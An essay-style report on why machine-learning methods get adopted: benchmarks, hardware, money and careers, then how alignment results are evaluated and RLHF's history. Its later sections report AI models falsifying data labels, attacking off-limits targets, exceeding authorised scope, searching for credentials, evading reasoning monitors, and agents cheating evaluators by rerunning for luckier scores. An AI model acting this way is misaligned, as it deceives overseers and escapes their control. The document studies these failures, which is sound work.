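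Repetition by outside groups also overlaps heavily with adoption. A company that tests a method on its own data has already begun adopting it, so a popular method will collect more repetitions because it is popular. Microsoft, for example, was using models like BERT in Bing before the TREC evaluation confirmed the gain. The failures are more informative, because researchers did try dynamic convolutions, capsules and many optimisers again, and the gains mostly did not hold up.

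The most serious problem is the selection of cases. People write histories of methods that won, and the failures they remember tend to have a famous inventor, a large prize or a later audit. A method that outsiders repeated on several tasks but that disappeared anyway would be strong evidence against the pattern. Such methods probably exist, but nobody writes about them.

A better test would score methods before anyone knows whether they will be widely adopted. Someone could take the new architectures and optimisers published in 2027, wait a year, and record whether the same recipe worked on at least two further tasks and whether at least two outside groups repeated the gain. If these features matter, by the end of 2030 methods with both should appear in the standard recipes of new open-weight language models at least three times as often as methods with an equally large first gain but neither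 feature. The prediction fails if the size of the first gain, or the fame of the laboratory, predicts adoption just as well.

Softpick is a small, current test of this pattern. It changes the Transformer's attention so that any word with less than an equal share of the attention gets none. Of the changes Zhao and colleagues tested, only Softpick, which they did not invent, both passed their stricter threshold and trained stably in the larger model. But they are one outside group, and they used one set of training settings and passages of only 1,024 tokens. If the pattern is right, Softpick should remain a minority choice unless other groups repeat the gain in larger models. If it becomes standard without that, outside repetition matters less than these fifteen cases suggest.

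## How much was evidence, and how much was hardware, money and people?

A gain over a strong baseline is only as convincing as the test used to measure it. Some scholars argue that the tests of the 2010s were not neutral, and that deep learning won partly under rules introduced alongside it. Others put more weight on chips, money or a few well-placed people. The records from speech, vision and translation are detailed enough to check these claims.

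### Choosing the test chooses the winner

Dotan and Milli describe two hypothetical models, A and B, where A performs better when training data is scarce and B performs better when it is plentiful. The people who decide how much data a benchmark provides therefore also determine which model wins.

Koehn and Knowles had already measured such a pair of curves for translation, and theirs crossed at about 24 million words of training text. A correctly run benchmark would therefore have ranked the phrase-based system first with 10 million words and the neural system first with 100 million. Dotan and Milli think that curves of performance against computing power can cross in the same way.

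ImageNet was much larger than earlier vision benchmarks. In 2010 PASCAL VOC had 19,737 images of 20 kinds of object, while the ImageNet contest had about 74 times as many images (1,461,406) of 1,000 kinds. The idea of such a large benchmark was unpopular at first. Jia Deng, who led the paper that introduced ImageNet, recalled people asking why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects before recognising one well. For two years the organisers ran the contest as a "taster" beside PASCAL VOC. After a Toronto team won in 2012, many researchers took the value of large data sets for granted.

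According to Dotan and Milli, the 2012 result cannot show by itself that deep learning is better. Anyone who treats it as decisive has already accepted that data and computing power should be plentiful. Dotan and Milli borrow a comparison from Lakatos. Newton's early theory of light dealt with refraction and Huygens's with interference, so choosing refraction as the crucial experiment means choosing Newton. The choice also involves social values. Methods that need huge data sets favour large companies, use more energy and make privacy harder to protect. Someone who has to explain a decision to the person it affects may prefer a decision tree, even if it makes a few more mistakes.

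In speech, the order of events does not fit this argument very well. SRI trained its feature networks on 1,800 hours of speech for a 2004 evaluation, when Gaussian mixtures were still the standard, so large speech tests came before deep networks. The Toronto students started with TIMIT, which has only three hours of speech. The argument fits vision better, but even there, nobody designed the test for deep learning. Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford built ImageNet while neural networks were out of fashion, and hand-designed features won the first two contests. The part of the argument that holds up best is that deep learning's success made researchers prefer tests of that kind afterwards.

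### One score instead of many judgements

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) cover a longer period, from the 1950s to 2021. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced benchmarks at DARPA and NIST, and read archives and old editorials. They also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms connected with five approaches to AI, and estimated how fast papers on each approach appeared.

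Their main contrast is between two ways in which a field can judge its own work:

| | Organic evaluation | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | many researchers, each for themselves | a central organiser |
| What counts | novelty, cost, explanation, reliability and more | one number or a few |
| Speed | months or years | almost immediate |
| Examples | peer review, citation | benchmarks, clinical trials |

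Most sciences use both, but Koch and Peterson argue that early AI had neither in working order. According to one account they quote, DARPA's managers judged projects partly by the "perspiration, and nervousness" of the speakers, because they couldn't assess the work themselves. Then in 1987 Charles Wayne ran a contest between a rule-based speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The Markov model won narrowly, then won clearly the next year, when five more teams took part, which settled a debate that had lasted years.

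For the next 25 years, benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models were each popular for a time, and reviewers still cared about theory and simplicity. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, as Dotan and Milli's figure does. Tables with one score per method have since largely replaced those plots, so readers can't tell whether the ranking of methods would change with more or less training data.

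From 2013 the rate of papers on neural networks rose sharply, while the rates for other approaches stayed flat in a fast-growing field. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, like a farm that gets high yields from a single crop. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, attributes it to a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and large networks. Benchmarks measure accuracy, which large networks are unusually good at. The networks are also hard to interpret, so reviewers have little to judge them by except the score, and the field comes to depend on benchmarks even more. A researcher who needs a record score does best to change the current best model slightly.

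*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes a second narrowing, in which Transformers displaced the convolutional networks used for images and the recurrent networks used for text.

The flat publication rates show that other methods lost ground, but not why. The rates would be the same if deep networks were simply better at most of the tasks people had. Benchmarking alone can't be the cause, since it had gone on for 25 years without producing a monoculture. Koch and Peterson accept this, and say that large data sets and graphics processors were the deciding factors.

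### Winning on the available chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then at Google, uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She adds that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try other ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that this effect can both help and hinder progress. Graphics processors sped up deep learning, but chips built around Transformers may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word.

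Deep learning had some luck. Nvidia's graphics chips were mainly for video games, and according to MacKenzie's *AI's Scale* (2026), the Toronto group trained its ImageNet network on two of them in Krizhevsky's bedroom. Hinton later said of the earlier failures that "it was mainly a question of scale," which nobody could have found out on the machines of the 1990s.

But Hooker defines a lottery winner as an idea that is not better than its rivals, and neural networks were better at speech recognition. The speech companies' own machines suited Gaussian mixtures, and networks were at first too slow for a live product. Graphics processors made the experiment possible, but they didn't determine the result, since Microsoft's shallow network needed about as much computation as its deep one and did much worse.

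It is also easy to blame hardware for an idea that failed for other reasons. Fishman and Hancox-Li discuss two features of real neurons that artificial networks lack. Real neurons respond only when their inputs change, and they transform each input before adding the inputs together. Neither feature caught on in artificial networks. The first is hard to run on standard chips, but the second often needs only a one-line code change. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute the lack of uptake to researchers caring more about what works than about resemblance to the brain.

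*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available and so creating a market for them. Google, which builds its own chips, can follow this advice more easily than a doctoral student can.

### Money came mostly afterwards

MacKenzie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold every year since the early 2010s. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, and Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Many of the tests also come from a few institutions. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher described a study of about 400 institutions in which 12 had created the data sets that accounted for at least half of all data set use.

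Companies have a reason to prefer scaling. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation is guaranteed to improve results, though by shrinking amounts, whereas intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

Most of this money, however, arrived after the first results. Microsoft's early investment in deep networks for speech was small, and its far larger investment in Gaussian systems gave it a reason not to switch. Google set up its deep learning group in 2011, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013. Money therefore helps explain how far the field went in one direction, but it does not explain well why the field started in that direction.

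### Students and careers

The speech method spread largely through Toronto students, who worked on it with Microsoft, Google and IBM. The three companies' tests were therefore not fully independent of its inventors, which weakens the evidence a little. But each company supplied its own recordings and a baseline that its own engineers had tuned, and the students could hardly have biased either.

Good connections were not enough to change the field. The people who built hybrid speech recognisers at Cambridge, Berkeley and SRI in the 1990s had access to its main institutions, but their gains were too small.

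Bao and colleagues studied how researchers' output and citations varied with how closely they stuck to their earlier work. For each of 5,359 people, they scored the similarity between the text of each year's papers and that of the person's older ones, from 0 to 100. They also ranked the new papers by citations among papers from the same conference and year. After 2012, a similarity score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower.

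This is a small penalty, and it came late. It was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew over the following years. By 2014 almost every ImageNet team was already using deep networks, so at least some researchers switched before citations gave most people a reason to. (These are not the same groups of people, so this is only a hint.)

Citations also share the weakness that Dotan and Milli see in benchmarks. The two conferences that Bao and colleagues studied moved towards deep learning, so a paper's citations partly reflect fashion. Ranking papers only against others on the same topic removed about a fifth of the penalty. In 926 matched pairs of similar researchers, those who stayed closer to their old work ranked only about one point lower, which could be chance.

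The most productive researchers changed least. As they had the most output to lose, this need not have been stubbornness.

### Tests that the rivals chose

The best reply to all this is that deep networks also won on tests that their developers had not chosen. Switchboard was a standard test for Gaussian systems long before Microsoft tried a network on it. Object detection was a challenge set by sceptics in computer vision. Professional translators who corrected machine translations by hand had less to correct when a network had produced them. Companies that would have saved money by keeping their old systems measured the improvement on their own users' speech and text.

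Every two years, structural biologists hold a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind entered it twice, and Koch and Peterson describe its machine-learning program, AlphaFold, as having effectively solved the task. But in a contest that social scientists ran in 2017 to predict the lives of families, machine-learning models could not make up for the sparse data.

Object detection is a less clear-cut case than it looks, because R-CNN did so well on PASCAL VOC only after training on ImageNet. PASCAL VOC was small, but R-CNN could also be trained on outside data.

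Even people who defend benchmarks accept much of the criticism. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, lists the objections, including the advantage that benchmarks give to large companies, and says, "All of this is true." But it also calls the success of benchmarks in driving progress undeniable.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Neither Dotan and Milli nor Koch and Peterson dispute that the networks made fewer errors. They argue that error rate, with no limit on data and computation, is not the only sensible measure of progress. Speech companies already used that measure because their customers wanted fewer wrong words. Evidence is therefore the main reason networks replaced Gaussian mixtures, even though most of the money, software and expertise then supported the mixtures. Chips largely explain why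 this happened around 2010 rather than in 1995, and the students explain why it spread so quickly.

The accounts conflict over what came next. A result on telephone calls or photographs is a good reason to use neural networks for those tasks, but a weak reason for a whole field to stop improving other methods. Nobody has given one of the alternatives comparable money, chips and talent for several years, so we don't know whether their decline was justified.

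### Questions without a score

Recent critics worry more about the questions that benchmarks leave out than about which method wins. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) criticize the "growing obsession" of computational linguistics with tables of scores, which they consider irrelevant to knowledge and harmful to the environment and equality. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that developers choose to highlight. Many are presented as measuring general knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science and engineering, especially mathematics. The paper concludes that the highlighted benchmarks work more as marketing than as measurement.

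AlphaFold's contest score did not measure understanding of how proteins fold. In 2024 Koch and Peterson wrote that biologists could now predict a protein's final shape but were no closer to that understanding.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues make the fullest argument in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026). They start from exaptation, the biologists' word for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another, as when jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if someone preserves them while they score badly. A form of backpropagation, the method for training deep networks, first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. Lotfi and colleagues would like conferences to rank papers in several ways, so that a paper could be accepted for its novelty without a record score.

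Some of their examples are weaker. They say that benchmarks favoured older translation methods for decades although neural ones existed by 1997, but Koehn and Knowles's curves suggest that neural systems were much worse when they had little training text. The conference accepted the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network, even though the paper claimed no advantage over existing methods and one reviewer had doubts. Every idea they name eventually succeeded, as they concede, so nobody can count the good ideas that were lost.

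Lotfi and colleagues' most important point is that whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on the judge, while whether a system is safe, interpretable or aligned depends on standards that people still dispute. They argue that nobody has yet shown that scores on the second kind of question track real progress. Speech researchers faced similar doubts in the 1980s, and the word error rate turned out to be a useful guide. But anyone can compare a transcript with a recording, whereas people who read the same refusal from a chatbot may disagree about whether it behaved well.

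## What must an alignment result show before developers adopt the technique?

Speech companies switched to neural networks after counting fewer wrong words on their own recordings. A company deciding whether to build an alignment technique into its models has no measure as reliable as that. People disagree about what a well-behaved model would do, the worst failures are rare, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. Many safety scores also rise as models become more capable, with or without the technique. An alignment result must address these problems before developers can learn much from the size of the improvement.

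### What a safety score counts

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 cover only known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Only two were designed to find failures that nobody had foreseen. Most benchmarks score each answer as a pass or a fail, so insulting someone counts the same as explaining how to make a nerve agent. Only 36 separate mild harm from severe harm, and the designers of just 14 gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines.

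Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a stranger problem in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct and $R$ is the share of the unsafe records that it catches. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that prints "unsafe" every time therefore gets $P = 0.527$ and $R = 1$, for a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that. A word error rate has no such loophole, because a recogniser that printed the same word every time would get nearly everything wrong.

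Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge and two other agent benchmarks on the same 18 models, and each benchmark ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest on AgentHarm, which scores how little of a harmful task an agent completes. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, clearing only 4% of them. AgentHarm counts failed harmful attempts as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

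The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues don't think the disagreement makes any of them invalid. But a technique that raises one safety score may leave the others unchanged or lower them. Small samples make it harder to tell how the scores are related. With seven models, two of the scores seemed to trade off, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

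### Failures too rare to count

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had it and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the final step of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. An automated monitor graded what they did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. "Serious" means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

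That is 0.063% of tasks against 0.135%, a relative gain of 53% and an absolute gain of 0.07 points. If the two models' flags are independent, the gap is about 3.8 standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But it took a very large test to see it. If a model fails on a share $p$ of tasks, the chance that a test of $n$ tasks finds no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With 500 tasks, Astra would have no failures 73% of the time and Sol 51% of the time. Zero failures in $n$ tasks rules out only failure rates above roughly $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 500 tasks that is 0.6%, about ten times Astra's measured rate.

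OpenAI's count also depends on how well the monitor grades and on tasks from OpenAI's own employees, which differ from customers' tasks. One kind of flag, for searching for passwords and other credentials, became more common with Astra.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers mostly measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In OpenAI's rerun of the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning contained signs of it in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had given any such sign, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful but covers only awareness that the models put into words.

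Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a test that simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. A 200-fold drop in errors would have been decisive in speech recognition, but Apollo said this result was not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was short and partly because Astra had mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting.

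The measured rate of test awareness depends on the test. Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5, an older model, was 27.7% in that round, but the news site Forkast reports that Apollo had earlier found 43% in a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% in GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates could also easily be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing that in its reasoning. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning under an odd rule, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra managed it in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. Researchers have less reason to trust the written reasoning of a model that can control it this well.

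Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the rules forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. The test overstates the danger if Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake. The institute could not yet say whether this was the reason.

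The headline alignment result in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, came from a different test of the same kind of behaviour. OpenAI planted a vulnerable but off-limits service next to hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. This result alone doesn't show that the problem has gone away. In this test, too, Astra's reasoning included a lot of what OpenAI calls metagaming, meaning thoughts about graders and oversight outside the task. Much of it was about whether the task was impossible on purpose. OpenAI suggests treating such tests like ones whose questions leaked into the training data.

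OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

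### Safety or just capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how much of a safety score is simply capability. They took 26 chat models and a dozen ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores into a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then found the weighting of the benchmarks, $PC_1$, along which the models differ most. Each model's capabilities score is its row of results combined with those weights:

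$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the rank correlation between its scores and the capabilities scores, as a percentage. For comparison, two capability benchmarks typically correlated at about 68% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. In this selection of their results, a higher score always means a safer model:

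| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answering questions on long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | writing answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
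| GCG | resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated strongly with capability. A developer could improve its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and announce the result as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. They also found that it was hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

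Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The formula used to measure it can affect how strongly the result correlates with accuracy. Across models, the Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

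One commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' post summarising their study, pointed out that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so a safety score could rise alongside capability because the safety training worked. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't prove a cause and may change with new models or techniques, and called them a starting point for asking which problems will persist as models grow.

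Wang and colleagues found that, among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with better scores on two knowledge tests were somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). Across 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether the difference is real. Models with similar knowledge scores could also differ a lot in safety depending on which company made them. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety in ways that scale does not explain, though each company contributed few models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, similarly found that training for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability more than added capability would predict.

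The simplest way around the problem is to test the same model with and without the technique and check that its capability has not changed. Ren and colleagues warn that such norms tend to erode. In research on how well image recognition models handle corrupted pictures, people proposed measures that controlled for capability but later drifted back to ones that did not.

### A shared audit tool

Petri, an open tool that Anthropic released in 2025, may be the closest thing in alignment to Charles Wayne's speech evaluations. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a kind of misbehaviour. One AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario meant to provoke that misbehaviour and holds a conversation with the model under test. Another model then scores the transcript. One group's scale for jailbreaks, for example, runs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 10 (concrete help with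 something harmful). The auditor makes up new scenarios each time, so the model under test cannot have memorised them.

Several groups now use the software. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its simulated hacking exercises on an internal version, and researchers at Anthropic have used it to compare training methods. But each group chooses its own seeds, scoring rules and judge, so scores from different groups are not comparable. Unlike Wayne's evaluations, the software does not require rival groups to report results on the same hidden data at the same time.

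### A gain that survived several checks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes one of the better study designs so far, from Anthropic's fellowship programme. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that fix ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and got back a score from a separate evaluator. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

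Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares they closed across the benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares, a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, so an agent could not score well by exploiting a single benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had agents work with only one, the gains did not generalise.

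They then checked the best methods in ways that answer many of the usual doubts:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Capability | no significant drop on tests of knowledge, maths or following instructions |
| A benchmark the agents never saw | better than the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Petri conversations of 1, 3 and 5 turns | better on almost every failure and length |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | the gain carried over |
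| 30 ideas from 28 human researchers | the agents' best method won on all seven failures that the ideas covered |

The human researchers had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on at least one of the failures, and each had up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

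The capability check could miss large losses. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method failed only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and all of these drops passed the check. A company that sells an assistant would care about losing ten points on instruction following, and would want a much larger test before believing that capability had held.

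Other limits are harder to fix with a larger test. Chen and colleagues mostly measured gains against an untrained model, which is a weak baseline, and studied only failures that already had public benchmarks. The auditor and judge in Petri were Claude models, like the agents, so they may share blind spots. Nobody tested whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same model to get a luckier score, though none of these attempts became a reported result.

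A follow-up came closer to a real product. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the agent's best dataset had about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, and no separate audit measured how much of the gain was general.

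### Who pays, and for what

Even a technique that shows a convincing gain has an alignment tax, which is the capability, speed or money lost compared with a model built without it. Those lost points on following instructions are one example. Another is OpenAI's monitoring of all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which the company says takes significant computing power.

Some alignment techniques earn back their cost, and people call these alignment windfalls. Training on human preferences made chatbots less offensive and also much more useful to customers. Resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or email, is probably another windfall, because few businesses want an assistant that strangers can hijack. On OpenAI's test of such attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% and Sol 96.23%, so about 94% fewer attacks succeeded against Astra.

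A technique that makes a model better at everything customers want is easy to adopt, but its effect on alignment can be hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues suspect that such techniques improve general capability rather than safety, and they would spend safety money on problems that don't go away as models get bigger. Some of those problems also matter commercially. Companies have a commercial reason to want resistance to jailbreaks, for example, and it did not rise with capability in Ren and colleagues' data.

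*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and will choose the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces a 10% risk of some disaster and will accept a 4% slowdown to reduce it, and that the risk reductions from different measures simply add up.

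| Measure | Slowdown | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring | 1% | 2 points |
| Extra safety training | 3% | 3 points |
| Human review of all major actions | 8% | 4 points |

The company adopts monitoring and training, and the risk falls to 5%. Safety advocates can now persuade the company to accept a 12% slowdown, which would allow all three measures and cut the risk to 1%. Or they can reduce the slowdown that human review causes. If it fell to 3%, the company could use monitoring and review within its original slowdown limit, and the risk would be 4%.

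Redwood Research thinks this model works when the developer, or someone bargaining with it, such as its staff, cares about the actual risk. It works badly when the pressure comes from outsiders with different beliefs, because the company then adopts whatever satisfies them. In the example, a regulator might insist on human review because an inspector can see people doing it. The company would slow down by 8% to remove 4 points of risk, when other safeguards could have removed 5 points with half the slowdown. How easily outsiders can understand and check a technique may then matter more than how well it works. This is one reason Redwood Research favours AI control, which means safeguards designed to work even if the model is acting against its developer. Outsiders can test those safeguards more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned.

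### What outsiders ask for

Governments have so far asked mostly for tests and paperwork. Forkast reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for release in June 2026 under a voluntary framework that gives testers access before launch. State laws go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). From January 2027, New York will also require frameworks, set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, a first for a US state according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

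None of the duties in these accounts requires a particular technique. A developer has to write down what it does and report what goes wrong, but it can choose its own methods. This avoids the mistake in the example, where the regulator picked the wrong measure. But an auditor in Illinois will still need some way to tell whether a company's methods work. By Redwood Research's reasoning, companies will also lean towards techniques that are easy to document. An auditor who relies on a few hundred test conversations will have trouble seeing failures as rare as Astra's, especially if the model can detect that it is being audited.

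## Which alignment techniques have been adopted, and on what evidence?

The most widely used alignment technique, training on human preferences, started with video games and simulated robots. It reached commercial language models about five years later, after people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without this training. Developers have since adopted a simpler version and added training on written principles and on the reasons for good behaviour.

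### Comparisons instead of scores

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The reward is easy to define for a game with a score but hard to define for a goal like a tidy table or a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind instead asked people to choose between examples.

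Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in which the program was doing better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a score $r$, and predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73%. The program then learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model, which stands in for the contractors. The contractors kept making new comparisons during training, which stopped the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

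The contractors judged less than 1% of the program's behavior. For simulated robots they made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, which took under an hour. Between 15 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the standard robot and Atari tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward formula.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the method at OpenAI to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. In an earlier attempt, the people comparing summaries had often disagreed with the researchers about which were good. This time the team trained them, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work, until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. (The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.)

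The team collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion weights, the larger size the team tested, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. But the feedback-trained models also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

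### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling. GPT-3 had learned to continue web text, so it was bad at following instructions. When the researchers asked it for a story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories.

The team trained its new models, called InstructGPT, in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the model practised on about 31,000 prompts with reinforcement learning, and earned for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$

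$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before this step. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. Without it, the model could find strange answers that the reward model overrates because the reward model's training data included nothing like them.

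The test used prompts from OpenAI customers whose data had not gone into training. The contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Other contractors, who had produced no training data, chose InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training the larger InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

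The evidence on safety was weaker. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%). It wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias.

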